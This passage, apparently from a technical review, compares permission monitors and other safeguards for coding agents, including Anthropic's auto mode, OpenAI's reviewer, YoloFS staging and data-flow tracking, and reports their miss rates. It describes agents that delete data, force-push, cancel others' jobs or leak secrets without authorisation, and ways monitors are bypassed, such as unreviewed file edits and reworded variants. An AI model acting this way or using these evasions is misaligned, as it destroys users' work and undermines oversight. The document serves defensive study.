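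The monitor is instructed to judge an action's real effect. If the agent writes a script and then asks to run it, the monitor is supposed to evaluate the script, even though the edit that created the file passed without review. The instructions are also strict about consent, treating anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it.

More than twenty default rules describe what to block, such as mass-deleting cloud storage, switching off logs, or changing jobs that the agent did not start. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* divides these rules into soft and hard ones. A user can override a soft rule, such as the one against force-pushing, by asking for that exact action, but no request overrides a hard rule, such as the one against sending data to outsiders.

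### What the monitor reads

The monitor receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions. The harness removes the agent's prose and the results of its tool calls.

Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't argue for its own action, for example by claiming to own what it is trying to delete. It removes the tool results because prompt injections usually arrive in them. A separate probe scans those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious. Anthropic also tested the monitor with other inputs on a set of real overeager actions. The monitor did worse when it was given the prose and results too. When it was given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

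The drawback is that the monitor has little information about the environment. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the monitor can't determine whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. Tool results can also contain evidence of a hazard, as they did in many of the harmful sessions Wang and colleagues studied, but auto mode's monitor doesn't receive them.

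### The first published results

In March 2026 Anthropic reported results on three sets of actions: a sample of its employees' ordinary tool calls, a small set of real overeager actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards, and a set of Anthropic-generated attempts to leak data, many of them obfuscated.

| Set of actions | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
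| 10,000 real tool calls | False positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | False negative rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic leaks | False negative rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but also releases some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught.

The 17% figure matters most for accidents, but it is based on the least data. It corresponds to about nine misses in 52, which by a standard calculation is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. The actions in the sample may also be easier to catch than those in real use, because the sample contains only actions that somebody noticed. The figure for leaks is more precise, at roughly 4% to 7% by the same calculation, but it describes attempts that Anthropic wrote for the test.

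### Danger recognised, consent misread

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the dangerous action, such as a force-push or a deletion, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had said "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change awaiting review. The monitor accepted that as permission for a force-push, which the user had not mentioned. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the monitor treated that approval as ongoing permission.

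The text of these actions did show that they were risky. The monitor misjudged whether the user had authorised them, which can't be determined from that text, even though it could see the user's messages. Anthropic reports that it tried to fix this by rewording the monitor's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The current documentation does say that asking Claude to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, an example close to the original miss.

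The monitor can also judge whether a user has consented to an action. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to grant a cloud role with full administrative control. Auto mode stopped it because the role went far beyond the request. An administrator setting up a colleague's account might properly grant the same role, so a filter could not judge the action from the role alone.

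### What the rates mean over 10,000 calls

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls and ten of them are harmful. Applying Anthropic's rates for the full system gives:

- Harmless calls blocked: 9,990 × 0.4% ≈ 40
- Harmful calls blocked: 10 × 83% ≈ 8
- Harmful calls let through: 10 × 17% ≈ 2

About one block in six would therefore stop something harmful. With the first stage alone, the monitor would block about 849 harmless calls and nine harmful ones. Adding the second stage would remove about 800 of these false alarms but let through one more harmful action.

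The ten harmful calls are an assumption, and the usefulness of a block depends heavily on it:

| Harmful calls in 10,000 | Harmless calls blocked | Harmful calls blocked | Share of blocks that stop harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 83 | 68% |
| 10 | 40 | 8 | 17% |
| 1 | 40 | About 1 | 2% |

If harm is as rare as in the last row, almost every block in the log would be a mistake, and someone reading it might well switch the monitor off. But after a false block in auto mode, the agent usually just reads the reason and tries something else. Forty retries in 10,000 calls are less disruptive than 40 interruptions, let alone the hundreds of prompts that manual approval might produce.

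The calculation also assumes that the 17% applies to these harmful calls. If they are harder to detect than the 52 in Anthropic's set, the monitor will catch fewer than eight.

### People and the monitor on the same commands

How good a monitor has to be depends on what it replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compares auto mode with human approval in an experiment and in real sessions.

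For the experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on a coding task in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At one point in each session, the text of an approval prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
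| The tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| The tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with the approval fatigue in the incident reports. Auto mode's block rate didn't change with the length of the session.

This is strong evidence that people click through prompts, but weaker evidence about the accidents in the public record. The test commands were blatant and unrelated to the task, which makes them the easiest kind for a monitor to reject. The testers were also not protecting their own code or customers, so they may have cared less than an engineer at work would. The published result covers only dangerous commands, so it gives no false positive rate to compare with the 89%.

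Real users don't seem to approve everything they are shown. Anthropic reports that by August, users accepted 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work. A plan is easier to judge than a shell command, but people also have more reasons to reject a plan, including taste.

To compare manual approval with auto mode in real sessions, Anthropic used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, taking them only from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database, and separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm graded 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those under auto mode.

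These users chose their own mode. Anthropic had advised against relying on auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure. Users who took that advice would have done their most dangerous work under manual approval, which would raise the rate of serious harm in that mode even if both methods were equally good at preventing it. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged minor problems more readily in auto mode, those sessions would lower its rate of serious harm. The difference may well be real, but this comparison can't show how much of it the monitor caused.

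Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these studies of its own product. It also paid Trajectory Labs for an independent test of prompt injection, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. That result is weak evidence that the monitor works, because even with permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of the attacks on average succeeded against Anthropic's latest models.

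### OpenAI's reviewer

OpenAI offers a similar monitor for Codex, and the published figures for it also come from its developer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports how the monitor handles requests to act outside the sandbox.

In an illustration of Codex use within OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox and need no review. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and denies seven. Codex finds a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stops to ask the user after the other three.

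The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had also approved. It denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour, a false negative rate of 9.7%. Auto mode's rate was 17%, but Anthropic measured it on 52 cases from real sessions while OpenAI used synthetic ones, so the two rates don't show which product is better. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands it should have stopped. An agent that ruins the project's own files inside the sandbox may never trigger a review.

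### An 81% miss rate on ambiguous requests

The first independent test, reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), produced a far worse figure. The researchers ran auto mode on 128 requests to delete old Git branches, cancel jobs on a cluster, restart services or remove stored files. Every request made the goal clear, but many didn't specify the exact targets. In a typical request, the user asked the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where other people had jobs with similar names.

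An answer key listed the targets the agent was allowed to touch in each task. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something. A model compared each action with the key. A person rechecked 50 of the model's judgements and agreed with 44.

| Actions | Unauthorised actions let through | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
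| 160 that the monitor reviewed | 64 of 91 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| 93 file edits that it never reviewed | 51 of 51 | 100% | 0% |

When the agent couldn't find the usual command for removing stored files, it deleted entries from `objects.json`, the project file where the simulated storage service listed them. The second step in auto mode's route let these edits through because the harness treated them as routine edits inside the project.

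These edits make up 51 of the 115 misses, but excluding them lowers the miss rate only from 81% to 70.3%. They therefore account for about 11 of the 64 percentage points between 17% and 81%. The other 53 points come from actions that the monitor did review, and presumably reflect harder cases and a different way of deciding what counts as a miss.

The simulation may also exaggerate the gap in coverage. Removing a line from a local list wouldn't normally delete anything from an actual storage service. The problem would be real in a project whose files control live systems, because an unreviewed edit could take effect the next time somebody deployed it.

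The monitor blocked 30% of the unauthorised actions it reviewed and 32% of the authorised ones, which is about as accurate as blocking at random. It was stricter in high-impact settings such as production, where it blocked more of the unauthorised actions but also more than a third of the authorised ones. Over the whole set, the agent completed 29.7% of tasks safely without any permission checks and 32.8% with auto mode.

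Ji and colleagues don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's. They designed the tasks to place permitted and forbidden targets side by side, whereas most ordinary work never comes near such a boundary. Their 81% applies when a user gives a vague instruction on a shared system, so it can't be used in the calculation for 10,000 everyday calls.

### Rules that nobody had stated

The monitor may have done no better than chance because it lacked the information it needed. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in November in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They repeated the 128 tasks with newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and with Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba. Claude Code's monitor approved 54% of the unauthorised actions, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%.

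Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor any tool result. In one task, the user asked the agent to remove old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership. Even a monitor with complete ownership records would have no basis for blocking the deletion.

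Yang and colleagues then added the missing rule to each request. One such rule allowed the agent to delete only development files that belonged to a user called alex and to one named component. They had the monitors judge the same recorded actions again, with and without the added rule.

| Monitor | Unauthorised actions approved: original request | With the scope stated | Authorised actions blocked: original request | With the scope stated |
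|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20% to 26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which making the monitor stricter could not have achieved alone. Switching to a stronger model did not produce a similar improvement. Claude Code's results on the original requests are based on only 24 unauthorised actions. Its monitor judged the same 24 on three occasions and missed 13, 10 and 16, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

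If the April actions resembled the November ones, these results mean that much of the 81% measures how a monitor performs when the user hasn't stated the rule that decides the case. Even so, the monitor fell short of Anthropic's own standard. Anthropic says that auto mode should block an agent that is told "cancel my job" and picks the closest match by name, so it should have blocked many of these guesses. But it would then have blocked the correct guesses too, because it couldn't tell them from the wrong ones.

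Stating the scope also helped the agents. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the rules included, they proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs, so the monitors had none to catch. However, the rules were complete and came straight from the answer key. A real user would have to think of them, and Yang and colleagues did not test incomplete or incorrect rules.

The remaining errors show that a monitor can have the rule and still not apply it. Codex's reviewer rates how well the user authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 30 unauthorised actions low on authorisation and medium on risk, then approved 16 of them. Its explanations for nearly all of those approvals mentioned that the action was small, limited or reversible, but cancelling a colleague's job may be all of these and still be wrong.

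### Facts about the environment

Anthropic has since relaxed its original design by giving the monitor a few facts that the harness gathers. These include the output of `git status` and whether the destination of a push is public or private. Under its new rules, the monitor uses the second fact to decide where confidential material may go.

The monitor has less reliable information about whether a repository is public. The August announcement describes a check on the destination's visibility before the push runs. According to Anthropic's documentation, the monitor treats a repository as private unless its host and name, or earlier messages and commands, indicate that it is public. If the agent looks up the repository's visibility, the monitor doesn't receive the result. However, the monitor treats any destination added during the session as external, according to Anthropic's guide to permission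 modes. As documented, this rule would cover a repository that an agent has just created for its screenshots.

Some evidence suggests that the additions help. Apollo Research, a safety company working with Anthropic, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the monitor, mainly by adding the new data rules and information about repository visibility and the state of Git. On attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Because Anthropic added the facts and rules together, the test can't separate their effects.

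Yang and colleagues did separate them, using the same procedure with nine models. The models approved 58% of the unauthorised actions under the original requests, and 59% when they were also given tool results and details of each target, such as its owner. When the requests stated the scope, the models approved 9%, and the same additions reduced this to 1%. A job's owner helps a monitor judge a cancellation only if the monitor has also been told whose jobs the agent may cancel.

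### Harm inside a trusted command

A monitor may miss harm inside a program that the user asked the agent to run, even if the request is clear and the monitor interprets it correctly. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 tasks of this kind. In one, the user asks for a database migration with `make migrate`, and the project's own migration code also drops three tables. Auto mode allowed the command, which was exactly what the user had requested.

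Each task has a harmless twin with the same request and command, but in the twin the program does only what its name suggests. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks with auto mode and in 71.6% when the same agent ran without an approval step. Auto mode blocked 3.9% of the harmless twins. On the broader SABER benchmark, harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and 19.7% without an approval step. The runs without an approval step used a different harness. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode's rules and two stages with an OpenAI model as the monitor, so the results test Anthropic's design more than the product its customers use.

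Wu and colleagues also tried a monitor that read the whole conversation, including shortened tool results. It reduced the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm to 17.6%, but it also blocked 61.8% of their harmless counterparts. Some of the programs were compiled, so an agent that opened the file to check it would have found machine code instead of readable instructions.

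## Checks on effects and permissions

A monitor may be unable to read a compiled program, but the program must still go through the operating system to delete a file and needs a valid credential to change a remote database. A check at either point works regardless of how the agent worded its command. For files, Zhong and colleagues recommend rules based on paths. One such rule covers every program that touches the file, so nobody has to list every command that could delete it.

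A check on an action's effects can't determine whether the user wanted them. A database server can detect that a table is about to be deleted, but not that it is a scratch table the developer no longer needs. These checks therefore limit what an agent can reach, or hold an effect back until someone can inspect it. The four methods are narrow credentials, approval at the point where harm would occur, tracking of where data goes, and staging, which keeps changes separate from the real files until a user accepts them.

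### Credentials that fit the task

An agent's credentials limit the damage it can do by mistake. The token that the PocketOS agent found covered the owner's whole Railway account. Railway's narrower tokens, as Abdelwahab describes them, limit where a token works but not which actions it allows. Crane needed his token to manage web domains, presumably those of the live service, so even a token limited to the production environment might have allowed the deletion. A token that could only manage domains would have prevented it.

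*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five places to narrow an agent's authority: the tools it has, the steps at which it may use them, the arguments it may pass, the data it gets back, and the authority it hands to a sub-agent. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, shows why the arguments matter. An ordinary credential lets an agent make transfers in general, even if the user asked it only to transfer $100 to Bob.

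Narrower permissions require someone to know more about the task before it starts. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could supply that knowledge. For each of 120 terminal tasks, a model had to state which files the agent would need to read, write or execute. The models often left out permissions that the task required while granting others that were unnecessary or sensitive. More reasoning only made each model more consistent in its own kind of error. Models did better when they first drafted a generous policy by working through the task and then audited each entry.

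Even with complete knowledge, more than one minimal set of permissions may be sufficient for a task. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), this is true of between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks for Microsoft Graph, an interface to Microsoft's cloud services, and 3.2% of tasks for Google's services. The alternative sets for a task always authorise different operations, so somebody has to choose which unneeded operations to allow.

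Granting an agent access one step at a time reduces the need to plan its permissions in advance. *Lingering Authority* (2026) gives the example of an agent that changes a timeout in one file and then has to carry the change over to a second. A program called PORTICO grants access to the second file for that step and revokes it afterwards. Somebody still has to declare beforehand that the task may need that file.

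Strict limits also make agents less useful. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, with and without a strict security policy. Under the policy, the agents could reach only listed network addresses, could write only to a few folders and could not act as administrator. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. The policy made seven tasks impossible, which explains at most eight points of any agent's loss. Most of the additional failures were runs that ran out of time or ended in a wrong solution. Limits fitted to each task might reduce these losses, but someone would have to write a separate set for each task.

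### Approval where the harm would occur

Salomon and colleagues recommend three changes for the team whose agents dropped two scratch tables: read-only access to production by default, temporary write access when a task needs it, and separate authorisation before any command that alters the structure of a production database. The agents could then work for hours and prompt a developer only when they needed to change production. If the database enforced these restrictions, they would also cover commands inside scripts.

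An agent must not be able to grant itself approval. If the credential for temporary write access is in a file on the agent's machine, an agent trying to get past an error may find and use it.

An approval should also lapse when the thing it covers changes. Wang and colleagues rebuilt an attack in which a tool changed after the user had approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval was tied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it was tied to a hash of the tool's description, a short code that changes whenever the text does. A saved approval for `npm test` has the same weakness as approval by name, because the script it runs can change. A hash of the package file would detect a new script, but not a new database address in a settings file.

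### Following the data

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates an outage. The agent reads logs that contain an API key, summarises the failures and prepares a Slack message to the on-call team. Each step is reasonable, but the message may reveal the key. A scanner that looks for the key's usual format will miss it if the summary contains the key in encoded form.

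Data-flow tracking labels information at its source and copies the label to everything derived from that information. Here the log's "secret" label passes to the summary and then to the message. If the Slack channel isn't cleared for secrets, the message doesn't go out, regardless of its text.

*SPA* (2026) explains two kinds of label. A confidentiality label records how sensitive information is and keeps it from unauthorised destinations. An integrity label records how trustworthy information is and keeps untrusted text, such as text from an unknown web page, from influencing important actions. A system called FIDES keeps one pair of labels for everything the model has read. After the model reads one secret and one untrusted page, the whole context counts as both.

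This caution can spread until it blocks harmless work, a problem known as label creep. Suppose an agent makes 20 tool calls and reads a secret at the fourth. That call and the 16 after it, 85% of the total, carry the secret label. A strict policy may block harmless calls among them, such as a push that fixes a typo.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) use this share to measure lost usefulness. They simulated thousands of tasks divided among several agents. Labels spread less with more agents, and less when only a few agents handled the sensitive calls. But more agents also meant more connections to monitor. No arrangement stopped the spread entirely, so a system also needs a safe way to remove labels. The simulations used no language models, so they show how labels spread but not how much real work a policy would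 block.

Tracking also takes computing time, and *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) calls the overhead of existing methods substantial. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes one such method, CaMeL, as separating the agent's sequence of actions from the data it handles. Davidovich and colleagues report that CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens and completed somewhat fewer tasks.

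A label might have stopped agents from posting the screenshots on GitHub, since an image of a billing page would inherit the label of the billing records. But somebody would first have had to label those records, and the system would have had to track the label from a database through a browser into an image file. Tracking would do little to prevent most accidental deletions, because a test suite that empties the live database, for example, doesn't send data anywhere.

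### One build command in YoloFS

Staging works well for deletions and overwrites because the original is kept until somebody accepts the change. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that sits between an agent's commands and the user's real files. In their example, the command `cargo build` compiles a program written in Rust that has a malicious dependency. The dependency's build script tries to read the user's SSH key, a credential for logging in to other machines.

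1. The agent runs the command without a prompt. Every file operation goes through YoloFS, including those of any program that the command starts.
2. The script tries to read the key. By default, access to the home directory needs permission, so YoloFS pauses the read and shows the user the path and the operation. The user refuses, and the script doesn't get the key.
3. YoloFS writes every change that the build makes to a separate store. The agent's later commands see the changed files, while the real ones stay as they were.
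4. When the command ends, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed and which read the user refused.
5. The agent recognises the attack, returns to the previous snapshot and tries a different dependency.
6. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them. The agent can't do either.

The user can turn an answer into a lasting rule for a path. A rule can allow access, ask every time, ask only before writes, permit only reads, or deny everything. A rule for a folder also covers its contents, unless a more specific rule applies. These rules are narrower than Codex's offer to stop asking about `sed -i`, because each applies only to one file or folder. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies access.

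After an agent returns to an earlier snapshot, YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes so the user can find out what went wrong. YoloFS adds little delay. In a test that repeatedly modified and rebuilt the Linux kernel, it was as fast as an ordinary filesystem except for 3.5 seconds at the end, when it committed more than 100,000 files.

### Side effects that the agent caught and missed

To test whether agents would use this information, Zhong and colleagues prepared 11 small projects in which a routine command also did hidden damage. Some commands ran a readable script, and three ran compiled programs. The agent was Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and nobody told it to look for damage. On its own, it let the damage happen in ten projects and stopped to ask the user in the other one.

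With YoloFS, the agent noticed and undid the damage in 8 of the 11 cases. In one case, a code formatter deleted two documentation files and rewrote two source files. The agent saw the list of changes, returned to the snapshot, read the script and concluded that it was destructive. In the rebuilt incidents that Wang and colleagues analysed, agents never named the hazard before they acted. With YoloFS, an agent doesn't need to foresee the hazard, because it can inspect the result and return to the snapshot.

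The agent accepted the damage in the other three projects, which involved a deployment, an installation and a configuration repair. The deployment script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original. The agent noticed the deletion but assumed it was a normal part of deployment. These changes stayed staged, so a user could still have rejected them, but no user reviewed them in the test.

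The agent was good at spotting effects that clashed with the task but poor at questioning effects that looked like part of it. Users may have the same difficulty. In the Cowork case, a review would have listed new copies and deleted originals, as expected when files move. An invented measurement would appear as an edit to a file the agent was supposed to edit. The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, whereas a review after a long session might list hundreds of files, and a tired user could approve that list as readily as they would a command.

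A separate test used 112 tasks to measure the effect on ordinary work. Each task involved one file operation, such as copying or deleting a file inside the project, outside it or through a link.

| Configuration | Tasks completed correctly | Interruptions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

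YoloFS more than halved Claude Code's interruptions, but Codex had just as few because it lets most commands run inside its sandbox. A program approved every prompt, so the results measure how often users would have to decide but not how well they would decide.

### Effects outside the filesystem

YoloFS doesn't cover databases or cloud services, so it would not have saved the records at PocketOS, DataTalks.Club or the Supabase site. For these systems, a way to undo an action usually has to be set up before the action runs. *CoAgent* (2026) proposes that every tool have three parts. For a command that deletes a database, the first part copies the database's structure and rows, the second deletes the database, and the third can restore it from the copy. Nothing can reverse a payment or an email to an outsider, so CoAgent delays such actions until other agents' earlier work is final.

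*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts effects in a similar way. It holds back the effects it can delay, reverses others if the task fails, and releases irreversible ones only when the task commits. This depends on someone classifying each tool correctly.

Chen and colleagues' Cordon, the system from the Slack example, combines staging with data-flow tracking. It makes local changes in a separate copy, holds messages and outside calls in an outbox, and checks the whole chain of steps before releasing anything. In a test, it stopped all 45 risky workflows before release, while checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14. Once a message has left the outbox, Cordon can only provide a record of it and help with the consequences. Holding messages back also delays agents that need a reply to continue.

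*Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep memory or state between sessions and found a rollback mechanism in only 27.

Hosting companies can make deletions reversible, as with the 48-hour delay that Railway (2026) announced on 1 May. The delay protects a company that notices in time that its database is missing, and most would notice within minutes. It probably wouldn't help if an agent deleted rows inside the database, because the volume itself would not be deleted.

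### Defences on the rebuilt incidents

Wang and colleagues tested defences on 62 of their replications, using fixes such as those from incident reports or vendors. For 25 of these replications, they also wrote a variant designed to get around the defence, typically by performing the same action in a different form. The table gives harmful sessions out of all finished sessions. Tool-layer checks sit between the agent and its tools.

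| Model | Tool-layer checks | Tool-layer checks, variant | Simulated user confirms | Data-flow tracking | Data-flow tracking, variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 3 of 144 | 7 of 69 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 12 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6 of 154 | 17 of 76 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 33 | 0 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 of 144 | 22 of 69 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5 of 144 | 22 of 69 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 | 2 of 12 |
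| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5 of 144 | 30 of 69 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 | 1 of 12 |

Across the five models, tool-layer checks let harm through in about 4% of sessions, but in 28% with the variants. In one variant, a check scanned outgoing messages for account balances, so the attacker asked for the balances in an attached spreadsheet, which the check didn't scan. These figures don't show that narrow credentials are easy to evade, because the table groups them with spending caps and lists of allowed and banned actions. Wang and colleagues report that the variants succeeded where a check had matched the form of an action, a description that fits lists better than credentials.

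The low rates without variants are partly due to hindsight, because many of the defences were developed in response to the same incidents they were tested on. The methods were also tested on different replications, so comparing them by column isn't fair. For instance, data-flow tracking may have been tested mostly on leaks, which it handles best.

The simulated user approved only actions that the task called for, and never got tired. Anthropic's hired testers were far less careful, so the zero rates of harm show what confirmation could achieve with an attentive and well-informed person. The samples were also small. By the statistical method that Wang and colleagues use, a model that caused no harm in 27 sessions could still have a true rate of up to 12%. They didn't test any variants against confirmation.

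GPT-5.6-luna finished a smaller share of tasks with confirmation (7 of 27, or 26%) than without a defence (94 of 234, or 40%). Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent stopped at the confirmation, or that the user refused a step the task needed. The other four models finished a larger share with confirmation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, finished 22 of 27 tasks (81%), compared with 134 of 234 (57%) without a defence. Confirmation seems unlikely to have made these agents more capable, so the tasks tested with it may have been easier.
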